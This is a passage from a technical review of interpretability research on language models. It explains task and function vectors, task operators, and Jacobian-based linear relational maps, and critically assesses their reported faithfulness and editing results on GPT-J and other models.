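They repeated this for eight operations and compared the combined vector with a function vector extracted directly from examples of the fourth task and with an ordinary prompt containing ten such examples. Accuracy here covers every query, including those GPT-J gets wrong when given examples.

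| Operation on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Name the company that makes a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Give the plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Give the past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
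| Give the antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Translate into French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The combined vector nearly doubled the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning on capitals, although no prompt used to build it asked for the last item's capital. GPT-J may have difficulty inferring two rules at once from ten lists, whereas each simpler task makes one rule obvious. In-context learning did better on French, with an accuracy of 0.45 against 0.06 for the combined vector. The combined vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight operations, but the difference for plurals is too small to be meaningful, and both vectors are nearly useless for antonyms.

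Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works because a model uses separate mechanisms to select a word and to transform it. But the success on capitals does not establish what the transforming mechanism is, because the difference between the "first-capital" and "first-copy" vectors could itself act as an offset from countries to capitals.

The results also vary between models. On capitals, Llama 2 13B scored 0.86 with examples, 0.73 with the extracted vector and 0.37 with the combined vector, whereas Llama 2 70B scored 0.81, 0.91 and 0.94 respectively. On French, the combined vector did poorly in both models, scoring 0.12 and 0.17.

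### One vector as one example

Some tasks may be impossible to express in a single vector, however researchers obtain it. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector of the kind Hendel and colleagues extracted acts like one example in the prompt, formed as a weighted blend of all the examples the model has seen.

They derive a limit from a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. Given examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x$, one layer of such a model can predict $\hat{y} = W'x$, where, apart from a constant,

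$$W' = \sum_i y_i x_i^T$$

Each example contributes one term, but a task vector replaces them all with one blended input $\bar{x}$ and one blended output $\bar{y}$, which gives the rank-one matrix $W' = \bar{y}\bar{x}^T$. For any input $x$, this matrix multiplies $\bar{y}$ by the number $\bar{x} \cdot x$, so every prediction lies along the same line.

Some tasks go both ways, such as changing each letter to the opposite case, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". A rank-one $W$ would need $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Since a rank-one matrix maps every vector onto the same line, $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap a vector only with itself or its negative.

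Dong and colleagues tested this limit on Llama-7B with prompts of ten examples. The table compares task vectors for each direction alone with prompts that mix the two directions.

| Task | Vector, first direction | Vector, reverse | Examples, both mixed | Vector, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Verb and its "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
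| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The letter-case row is the most convincing because the model solves the mixed task perfectly from examples, but with a task vector it often gives the right letter in the wrong case. In the French row, the model does poorly even with examples, so the vector accounts for only part of the error.

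The experiment is more persuasive than the theory. Taken literally, the theory's rank-one matrix could not turn 26 lower-case letters into 26 different capitals, because all its outputs lie on one line, but the task vector did this with 91 per cent accuracy. Real transformers must therefore do more with the vector than the simplified model does. The explanation for antonyms has the same problem. Dong and colleagues treat them as pairs with $y = -x$, but a rank-one matrix can reverse only vectors along a single line, not every pair of opposites in the language.

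If one vector acts as one example, several vectors should do better. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-13B by placing a different task vector at every arrow in prompts with one to four examples. On two-way tasks, this was 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate than using a single vector in the same prompts. The gain is smaller than we would expect if the number of vectors were the main obstacle.

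Whether a model forms a usable vector may depend on its training. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as linear regression. Vectors representing the task emerged only in prompts without a separator between input and output. They were often weak, and in deeper models the information seemed to spread over several layers. Yang and colleagues found no sign of the task when they used a separator, as Hendel and colleagues had. The linear transformers of Dong and colleagues did form task vectors at such separators, and the difference between these models and Yang's may explain the disagreement.

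### Scaling as well as adding

Adding a vector is also a simpler change than the one that examples make inside an attention head. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, work out that change exactly. The output of a head is a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions, with weights that sum to 1. Let $w$ be the share of the weight that falls outside the examples, $u'$ the output the head would have if it could not see the examples, and $b$ the part of the output that comes from them. Then

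$$u = w\,u' + b$$

If a head gives 70 per cent of its attention to the examples, $w$, the share left for the query, is 0.3. The examples then add $b$ to the head's output and scale the query's contribution down to 30 per cent. An added vector can reproduce the addition of $b$ but not the scaling.

The identity holds for every prompt, but $w$ and $b$ differ from one prompt to the next. Xiong and colleagues average them over prompts for the same task, apply the averages to every head in a prompt without examples, and call the result a task operator. They compare it with task vectors and function vectors on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, using eight examples for extraction. The table shows the results for the larger model of each family. Reversing a sequence or removing its duplicates is hard because the answer depends on every item.

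| Model and task | Examples in the prompt | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 71.1% | 53.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reversing | 48.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, removing duplicates | 37.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, reversing | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, removing duplicates | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |

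The function vector scores 57.0 per cent in the last row, so one added vector can sometimes handle such a task. The operator is far ahead in the other results on the two sequence tasks, but unlike a function vector, it scales as well as adds, acts in every layer, and covers every token of the prompt and the answer rather than only the last token of the prompt.

A single vector may fail at reversing largely because it enters the model at only one token. On Qwen3 4B, the operator got 39.1 per cent of reversals right, but only 7.8 per cent when Xiong and colleagues limited it to the fixed words of the prompt template, even though it still scaled and added there.

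To isolate the effect of scaling, they also tried operators with only $w$ or only $b$, again limited to the template. Both scored zero on translation, capital letters and the other simple tasks, where the full operator did well. They conclude that adding alone is not enough, but on the same model an ordinary function vector, which only adds, reached 94.5 per cent on capital letters, and a task vector reached 43.8 per cent on translation. More likely, an operator that adds $b$ in every layer also has to shrink what is already there, or the additions overwhelm it. A function vector adds only once, so it can do without the scaling.

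Task operators also lose most of the compactness that made function vectors interesting. In Llama 3.1 8B, a function vector is 4,096 numbers. An operator needs 131,072 numbers for $b$ at each template position it covers (4,096 in each of 32 layers), as well as one value of $w$ per head.

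## Estimating an affine map for a relation

Unlike a function vector, which is the same for every query word, a map for a relation has to take the subject as input, because "plays the instrument" has a different answer for Miles Davis than for Carol Jantsch. Hernandez and colleagues therefore needed a hidden state that already encodes the model's information about the subject, and a way to approximate how the later layers process it.

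### Why the subject's last token

They took this state from the last token of the subject's name, the position causal tracing had singled out. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) then explained in more detail what happens there. The study covered GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using CounterFact prompts that each model answered correctly (1,199 for GPT-J).

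Geva and colleagues mainly used attention knockout, which stops the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens, and applied it to five layers of GPT-J at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject later. The 60 per cent figure is somewhat inflated, because these models perform worse whenever they cannot attend to the first token of a prompt, whatever that token is. When the researchers left that connection open, the loss was up to 40 per cent.

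They next applied the logit lens to the subject's state at each layer and measured what share of the 50 most probable tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For the American footballer Joe Montana, GPT-J's state at layer 22 decodes to words such as "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Most of this increase comes from the early perceptrons. In GPT-2 XL, switching off ten consecutive early perceptrons at the subject's position cut the share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 per cent. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

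Attention then extracts the one attribute needed to complete the prompt. In 76.7 per cent of the GPT-J prompts, the attention output at the last token decoded to the model's final answer in at least one layer. The figure fell to 27.8 per cent when the last token could not attend to the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state when attention extracted it, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent fact.

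The most direct evidence for the last subject token also comes from GPT-2 XL. Geva and colleagues blocked attention to all but one of the subject tokens. The probability of the answer usually stayed the same if the remaining token was the last one, and typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent if it was not.

This account makes an affine map plausible. Once its attention weights are fixed, a head multiplies the normalised states it attends to by a fixed matrix. If a single head did all the extraction, the step from subject to object would be nearly linear. But several heads may contribute, their attention weights can change with the subject, and the perceptrons above them are nonlinear, so the computation could be far from affine. The roles of attention and the perceptrons may also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early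 perceptrons are important in GPT-type models, but that attention matters more than the perceptrons in Qwen-based ones.

### From a nonlinear function to a matrix and a vector

As before, $s$ is the state at the subject's last token and $o$ is the final state at the end of the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues treat the computation from $s$ to $o$ as a function $o = F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. To evaluate $F$ at another $s$, one would overwrite the state only at that position and run the remaining layers as usual.

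Near any particular subject $s_0$, a smooth function has a first-order Taylor approximation:

$$F(s,c) \approx F(s_0,c) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \big(F(s_0,c) - Js_0\big)$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian at $s_0$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in $o$ changes with the $j$-th number in $s$. The bracket on the right does not depend on $s$, so this is an affine map. Any smooth function has such an approximation close enough to $s_0$. Hernandez and colleagues make the stronger claim that one matrix and one vector also work for other subjects, whose states may be far from $s_0$.

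To estimate them, they draw eight subject-object pairs at random for a relation and write one prompt for each subject. The prompt first states the other seven facts in full, then ends with the eighth subject and no object. With three pairs instead of eight, it might have one line giving LeBron James's sport as basketball and another giving Roger Federer's as tennis, then end with the unfinished line "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The examples make it more likely that GPT-J will answer with the object rather than some other plausible continuation. For each prompt they record $s_i$ and $F(s_i,c_i)$ and compute the Jacobian $J_i$ at Messi's last token. They then average:

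$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(s_i,c_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

Finally they multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$, which gives the finished map:

$$o \approx \mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

Decoding the result with $D$ gives the map's prediction for a new subject.

Each Jacobian gives an estimate of every one of the roughly 16.8 million entries in $W$, which makes it possible to work with only eight examples. Eight pairs of input and output vectors alone could not determine that many entries. The method took about 30 minutes per relation at a single layer when Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. A researcher who only wants predictions can avoid most of this computation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability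 Without the Relation*, calculate the product of a Jacobian and a given vector without producing the full matrix, which takes a small, constant number of passes through the model.

### When the errors average out

Hernandez and colleagues justify the averaging by supposing that the model is affine apart from an error $\varepsilon$:

$$F(s,c) = Ws + b + \varepsilon(s), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(s)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon'(s)] = 0$$

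Both the error and its derivative must average to zero over the subjects of the relation. Differentiating the equation gives $F' = W + \varepsilon'$, so the average Jacobian is $W$. Subtracting $Ws$ from both sides and averaging gives $b$.

The argument for $b$ has a gap. It assumes that the average matrix times $s$ is subtracted, but the procedure subtracts each subject's own Jacobian times $s_i$, and the results can differ even if both conditions hold. For example, take $F(s) = s^2$ in one dimension, with subjects at 1 and −1. The slopes there are 2 and −2, which average to 0, and the function equals 1 at both points. The right map is therefore the constant 1, and its errors meet both conditions. But the tangents at both points cross the vertical axis at −1, so the procedure returns $b = -1$. To recover the right $b$, the product $\varepsilon'(s)s$ must also average to zero. Hernandez and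 colleagues do not check this condition separately, so the evidence for the estimates is how well the maps predict.

### Why the slope needs scaling

The scaling factor $\beta$ is needed because the errors don't average out exactly. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales $s$ before it reaches the next components and $o$ before it reaches the decoder. A change in the size of the input therefore doesn't produce a matching change in the size of the output, so a Jacobian that gets the direction of a change right can still get its size wrong. Hernandez and colleagues found by measurement that the estimates are too small, but this explanation doesn't show why they are too small rather than too large.

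For pairs of subjects, the actual difference between the two outputs was larger than the difference that $W$ predicts in the same direction. The factor was about 2.5 for the sport an athlete plays, 3.1 for the category an object belongs to, 4.2 for capital cities and 4.3 for the birthplace that a name suggests.

These ratios probably overstate the error in the slope. Suppose $W$ predicts a change of length 1, and the actual change is the predicted one plus an unrelated, perpendicular change of length 1.2. The actual change then has length 1.56, and the prediction's component in that direction has length 0.64. The ratio is 2.4, even though the slope has no error. Some of the measured gap may therefore be nonlinear behaviour that no rescaling of $W$ could reproduce.

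To choose $\beta$, Hernandez and colleagues tried values from 0 to 5 on all the relations. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the model give the same first token, and causality is the success rate of edits made with the inverted map.

| β | Mean faithfulness | Correlation of faithfulness with causality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
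| 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 2.25 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

They chose a $\beta$ of 2.25 because the two measures agreed best there across relations. The edits always use a $\beta$ of 1, so the choice affects only faithfulness, which hardly changes between 2 and 2.5. When $\beta$ is 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject, but it still matches the model 17 per cent of the time because some relations have only a few possible objects.

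The original study used one value of $\beta$ per model, shared by all 47 relations, which leaves little room for overfitting. For each relation, it tuned only the layer and a setting for the edits. Rohweder and colleagues mistakenly write that it fitted $\beta$ separately for each relation.

The best value of $\beta$ depends on the relations. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, found that 7 worked best for a different set of relations, also on GPT-J. Valer and colleagues call the method highly sensitive to $\beta$, but average faithfulness on GPT-J stays between 0.52 and 0.59 for values between 1.5 and 5. Individual relations may vary more.

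### A case where β changes the answer

$\beta$ can change which token the decoder ranks first because it multiplies only $Ws$, which changes the balance between the subject-dependent term and the constant $b$. Scaling the whole vector would not change the top-ranked token, because the decoder rescales its input.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the effect. The first number in $o$ is the score for "trumpet" and the second is the score for "guitar". Both example subjects are guitarists.

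| Example | $s_i$ | $F(s_i, c_i)$ | $J_i$ | $F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guitarist | (1, 2) | (2.2, 3.8) | $\begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$ | (1, 3) |
| Second guitarist | (1, 1) | (1.8, 5.6) | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$ | (1, 5) |

Averaging the last two columns gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

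If Miles Davis has the state (3, 1), then $Ws$ is (3, 0.5). With $\beta = 1$ the map returns (4, 4.5), and the answer is "guitar". $Ws$ favours the trumpet, but the constant, which comes from two guitarists, outweighs it. With $\beta = 2.25$ the map returns (7.75, 5.125), and the answer is "trumpet". The answer changes at $\beta = 1.2$. If $\beta$ is above 6, the map makes the opposite mistake and assigns the trumpet to the second guitarist.

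Rohweder and colleagues use a slightly different map. They put $\beta$ inside the constant as well, averaging $F(s_i,c_i) - \beta J_i s_i$, and the whole expression becomes

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(s_i,c_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ magnifies only the difference between the new subject and the examples, whereas in the original map it also magnifies whatever all the subjects have in common. For a given $\beta$, the outputs of the two versions differ by the same vector for every subject. That difference can still change the top answer, so a $\beta$ tuned for one version may not suit the other.

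### The layer from which to read the subject

For the sport an athlete plays, the map works well when $s$ comes from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, and much worse after that. Other relations show a similar rise and fall at different depths. One would expect the rise if the early layers are still adding facts about the subject. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the fall occurs because predicting the next word displaces the stored facts in the upper layers. For example, when the next word after "Lionel Messi" is "plays", his sport doesn't help predict it.

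They tested this by removing the words of the relation, so that each line contained only a name followed immediately by a sport, as in "LeBron James basketball". Faithfulness then kept improving in the upper layers instead of falling, as their explanation predicts.

For each relation, the main results use the layer at which edits to the subject worked best, rather than the layer that gave the best predictions, because faithfulness and causality then agreed more closely across relations. This choice favours early layers because an edit changes the state at only one token after one layer, and by then later tokens may already have copied information about the original subject from the layers below.

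The published settings for GPT-J cover 46 relations. None uses a layer above 11, and 27 use layer 6 or earlier, including two that use the token's vector before any layer has processed it. The capital cities map uses layer 3. In these early layers, the subject's state probably lacks some of the facts that Geva and colleagues found in the upper layers. If so, $W$ must approximate some of the enrichment as well as the extraction, which makes its success on capitals more surprising, unless GPT-J adds the main facts about countries very early.

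### Examples and wording

The choice of examples could affect the map, as it did with the two guitarists. Hernandez and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure 24 times for each relation, using different random sets of eight examples, and reported the averages.

The wording of the prompt made little difference on the four relations tested. Faithfulness was 0.84 to 0.87 across four ways of asking for a capital, 0.78 to 0.81 across three for a sport, 0.41 to 0.46 across three for an occupation, and 0.92 to 0.93 across two for a superlative. These gaps are mostly smaller than the variation between random sets of examples. But the wordings were all quite similar, so the test is weak evidence about more unusual phrasing. Valer and colleagues, who used a trained probe instead of Jacobians, found that changing the labels for true and false statements barely changed the results on Llama-3.1-8B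 but changed them considerably on Gemma-2-2B.

The seven completed facts in each prompt come before the subject, so the subject's state can already contain a hint that the relation is about sport. If the map depended on that hint, it would fail on a state taken from a prompt containing only the name. Hernandez and colleagues also found that maps estimated with the longer prompts gave similar results on such states. This suggests that the object can be recovered from what GPT-J computes for the name alone.

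### Whether the constant is needed

Paccanaro and Hinton represented each relation with only a matrix. Xia and Kalita tested whether that is enough for a transformer by decoding $Ws$ without $b$, which means $\beta$ has no effect. They adapted the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 categories of 50 word pairs, and estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples, as in the original procedure. On GPT-J they tried layers 3 to 9, kept the best result for each relation, and averaged over four runs.

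| Relations on GPT-J | $Ws$ alone | $\beta Ws + b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between forms of a word | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations, such as facts and word meanings | 40% | 61% |

The constant makes little difference when the object is another form of the subject, as in "child" and "children" or "manage" and "manager". Xia and Kalita conclude that the model encodes such relations almost entirely by multiplication. Maps that only add a vector to $s$ could not reproduce these relations.

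Two details weaken the 90 per cent figure. First, the full map used $\beta = 7$, which makes $b$ small compared with the rest, so the two maps were bound to be more alike than at 2.25. Second, the score compares only first tokens. If the tokeniser splits a noun after its stem, a map that returns the adjective "righteous" is scored as correct for "righteousness". Xia and Kalita counted how often the top prediction was the full form. It was in all 42 cases for plurals, but for nouns ending in "-ness" it was the full form in only 7 cases, the bare stem in 35 and something else in 6. They describe these counts as a consistent preference for the correct forms, which is true of plurals but not of "-ness". For some relations, $W$ may mostly carry the same word from a middle layer into a form that the decoder can use.

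Including the constant also improved accuracy on Llama-7b, and by more than on GPT-J. Accuracy rose from 56 to 68 per cent for plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, and from 19 to 70 per cent for the colours of things.

For facts, the constant seems to specify which relation the map computes. Rohweder and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B by combining parts of two maps, one for capitals and one for largest cities. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete capital map got 12 countries right. Its constant combined with the subject-dependent part of the largest-city map also gave 12 correct capitals, while the constant alone gave none. The opposite combination gave 8 correct largest cities, compared with 12 for the complete largest-city map.

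The two subject parts were therefore largely interchangeable, at least for these closely related relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found something similar on a larger scale in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. They heavily compressed a whole collection of these maps without losing much accuracy, which would be hard if each relation's matrix were unlike the others.

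## Testing the map: prediction, editing and reading hidden knowledge

Averaging Jacobians gives a matrix and a vector for any relation, even one that GPT-J computes in a completely nonlinear way. Hernandez and colleagues therefore tested each map by using it to predict answers for new subjects and by running it backwards to edit the subject.

### The relations

Hernandez and colleagues' test set has 47 relations and about 11,000 subject-object pairs. GPT-J gives the correct object for about half of the pairs when the prompt includes eight examples of the relation, and the tests use only those pairs.

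| Category | Relations | Facts | Answered correctly by GPT-J | Mean faithfulness | Mean causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Common sense | 8 | 374 | 219 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The means in the last two columns weight every relation in a category equally. The bias category's means cover only six relations because GPT-J gave too few correct answers about the gender associated with a university degree.

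GPT-J can answer a question correctly by guessing. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) point out that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. For such facts, the model may hold no information about the particular subject for a map to extract.

### Predicting the model's answers

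In symbols, a prediction counts as faithful if

$$\arg\max_t D(\mathrm{LRE}(s))_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s,c))_t$$

At a β of 2.25, the mean score is 0.59, but scores vary widely between relations. Of the 46 measured, 22 score above 0.6 and two score below 0.1. The last column of the table gives causality, the success rate of edits.

| Relation | Facts tested | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
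| Adjective to comparative | 60 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to past tense | 61 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to capital | 16 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 244 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Person to university | 41 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| City to country | 18 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Star to constellation | 276 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Task to tool | 31 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Company to headquarters | 316 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 206 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
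| Company to chief executive | 90 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

GPT-J answered all of these questions correctly, so the low scores mean that the map fails to reproduce knowledge the model can use.

Relations with few test facts tend to score higher than those with many, so giving every fact the same weight would lower the overall mean from 0.59 to about 0.49. Only two of the 13 relations with more than 100 test facts score above 0.6, compared with 11 of the 18 relations with fewer than 20.

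Small test sets make scores less precise. They do not by themselves raise scores, but they may contain easier subjects. Rohweder and colleagues tested their capitals map for OLMo-3-7B on 22 countries, nine from the original dataset and 13 that appear less often in text. The model could name every capital, but the map got seven of the nine right and only five of the 13. A score of 0.88 on 16 countries may therefore be a poor guide to how well a map works on less familiar ones.

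Christ and colleagues report a lower mean of 0.41 for maps estimated from eight examples on GPT-J, using the same 47 relations. They compared each map's prediction with the true object, not with GPT-J's answer. A map that reproduced one of GPT-J's errors would therefore count as wrong, so the two means measure different things.

### What a matching first token can hide

A prediction counts as correct if its first token matches, both in testing the maps and in selecting the facts that GPT-J can recall. This matters little in the 26 relations whose objects all begin with different tokens, but it can matter a lot in the others. The 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's tokenizer, because so many names begin with "University of". GPT-J can pass the filter by producing "University", and the map can then match that token without identifying a particular university.

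Rohweder and colleagues found a serious case of this in OLMo-3-7B. The model's top token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, or 59 per cent. The map's faithfulness was also 0.59, so a map that always returned "University" would have scored the same. GPT-J's faithfulness of 0.64 on the same relation is suspect for the same reason.

Parents' names share first tokens even more often. The names of the 962 mothers begin with only 380 different tokens, and those of the 968 fathers with only 400, since many people share a first name. Shared first tokens make the test easier to pass, yet the maps score only 0.14 for mothers and 0.07 for fathers. These low scores are therefore stronger evidence of failure than the universities result is of success.

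The tokeniser can also inflate faithfulness to a perfect score. OLMo's tokeniser puts a separate space token before a year, so for two relations about presidents, the model and the map both predicted a space and faithfulness was 1.00. When Rohweder and colleagues put the space in the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. GPT-J's tokeniser keeps more of the year in the first token, but still produces only nine different first tokens for 15 birth years.

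Some of the high scores for forms of a word may have a similar cause. Christ and colleagues trained a set of maps and applied each to the subjects of every other relation. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective.

Even without shared tokens, a map can score well by giving the most common answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this on four newer models, using maps they fitted by regression. Always giving the model's most frequent answer for a relation scored about 0.20 on average, while the maps scored 0.53 to 0.56. On GPT-J, a map reduced to its constant term matched the model 17 per cent of the time. Common answers explain part of the maps' average score, but most of it requires information about the subject.

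### Simpler maps as baselines

Hernandez and colleagues compared the full map with four simpler alternatives. It was more faithful than all of them in every category of relation.

The logit lens decodes the subject's state without a map. It scored low, so the answer is not already the state's most prominent word. An offset adds the average difference between $o$ and $s$ over the eight examples. It also did worse than the map, so the matrix has to do more than pass the subject's state through unchanged.

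A linear regression fitted to the same eight examples tests whether the Jacobian adds anything. The regression did worse than the Jacobian-based map, but this comparison applies only to very small samples. Lu and colleagues had many more examples for most relations, and their regressions predicted the models' answers reasonably well.

The last alternative applies the map to the subject's input embedding, which is the vector for the subject's last token before any layer processes it. If the map needed only the identity of the word, this should work almost as well. It usually did much worse, which suggests that the map relies on what the early layers add about the subject. The main results do use the input embedding for two relations, the gender of a first name and the year of a president's election. This makes sense for first names, because the name alone indicates the gender. The reason is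 less clear for presidents, and that test contains only about ten facts.

### Editing the subject

To test whether GPT-J's prediction depends on the information the map reads, Hernandez and colleagues ran the maps backwards.

Suppose GPT-J answers "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens. Let $s$ and $o$ be the subject and output states for Davis, and $s'$ and $o'$ those for Stevens. If the map is right for both, subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant:

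$$o' - o = \beta W(s' - s)$$

Solving for the difference between the subjects gives the edit:

$$\Delta s = s' - s = \tfrac{1}{\beta} W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

Edits of this size were too weak, so Hernandez and colleagues set β to 1 for editing, which makes the edit 2.25 times as long. They add $\Delta s$ to Davis's state at one layer and run the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

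Inverting $W$ needs care because it can amplify errors. A matrix stretches space by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions. These amounts are its singular values, and inverting the matrix divides by them. Suppose one singular value is 10, another is 0.01, and $o' - o$ contains an error of 0.1 in each direction. After division the errors are 0.01 and 10, so a direction that hardly affects the answer dominates the edit.

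Hernandez and colleagues therefore keep only the $\rho$ largest singular values:

$$W^\dagger = \sum_{i=1}^{\rho} \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, v_i u_i^T$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is a singular value, $v_i$ the matching direction among subject states and $u_i$ the matching direction among output states. For GPT-J, the best rank $\rho$ ranged from 17 for the gender of a name to 243 for antonyms, out of a possible 4,096. As the rank increased, edits improved up to about 256 and then got worse, while faithfulness stayed stable.

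The success rate averaged 0.81 over the 46 relations. To find out how much of the remaining failure came from the map, Hernandez and colleagues also replaced Davis's whole state with Stevens's. For the relations they plotted, the edits did about as well as this replacement at every layer.

Another possibility is that the edit simply writes "guitar" at Davis's position, where later layers can copy it. To test this, the researchers replaced Davis's state with either the output state $o'$ or the decoder's stored vector for "guitar". Both replacements gave different results from the edit, so the edit does more than insert the answer.

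GPT-J also wrote fluent text after the edits. It continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band", credited Google with creating Siri, and gave "walked" as the past tense of "close". Hernandez and colleagues do not report whether the edited model still gives Davis's own birthplace or gives Cat Stevens's instead. An edit that made GPT-J treat one subject as the other in every respect would pass their test.

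The 0.81 is probably a little too high, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the rank for each relation by how well the edits worked. They do not describe setting aside separate facts for this choice. With only ten or twenty facts, some combinations of layer and rank will do well by chance. This affects faithfulness less, because they did not choose the settings to maximise it.

The main finding from the edits is that they still change the answer when the steps are large and when the matrix comes from other musicians. It is less surprising that the edits work at all. Unlike a trained probe, a Jacobian measures how the model's own output responds to changes in the state, so a very small step calculated from Davis's own Jacobian is almost certain to move the output in the intended direction.

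### Why edits succeed more often than predictions

Causality is higher than faithfulness for 44 of the 46 relations, often by a wide margin. The map predicts the right country for only 44 per cent of cities, but edits based on it succeed 89 per cent of the time. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that a map can work for editing even when it does not fully capture the model's computation.

One reason is visible in the equations. A prediction needs the right constant $b$, but an edit does not, since the constant cancels. Take an invented model that computes

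$$F(s) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} s + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the first output is the score for "trumpet" and the second the score for "guitar". If Davis has the state (3, 1), the model returns (4, 1.5) and answers "trumpet". Now suppose that the estimated map has the right matrix but a constant of (1, 4). It returns (4, 4.5) and wrongly predicts "guitar".

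Suppose Stevens has the state (1, 4), for which the model returns (2, 3), or "guitar". The difference between the two outputs is (−2, 1.5), and the inverse of the matrix turns this into (−2, 3). Adding that to Davis's state gives (1, 4), exactly Stevens's state, so the edit works perfectly even though the map cannot correctly predict Davis's instrument.

Editing is also easier than forward prediction. The target $o'$ comes from running GPT-J on Cat Stevens, so the map does not have to compute the new answer. After the edit, the model's own upper layers produce the final prediction, and they may still output "guitar" if the edited state is only roughly right. In a forward prediction, the map's output goes straight to the decoder without passing through those layers.

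Causality is therefore the weaker test of whether the whole map is correct. It mainly tests whether $W$ has the right directions.

The two scores have a correlation of 0.84, so maps that predict well usually also edit well. Part of this correlation may be due to the number of possible answers, since it is easier both to guess the answer and to switch it when a relation has only two objects. The correlation fell to 0.74 when Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank for the best faithfulness instead of the best causality.

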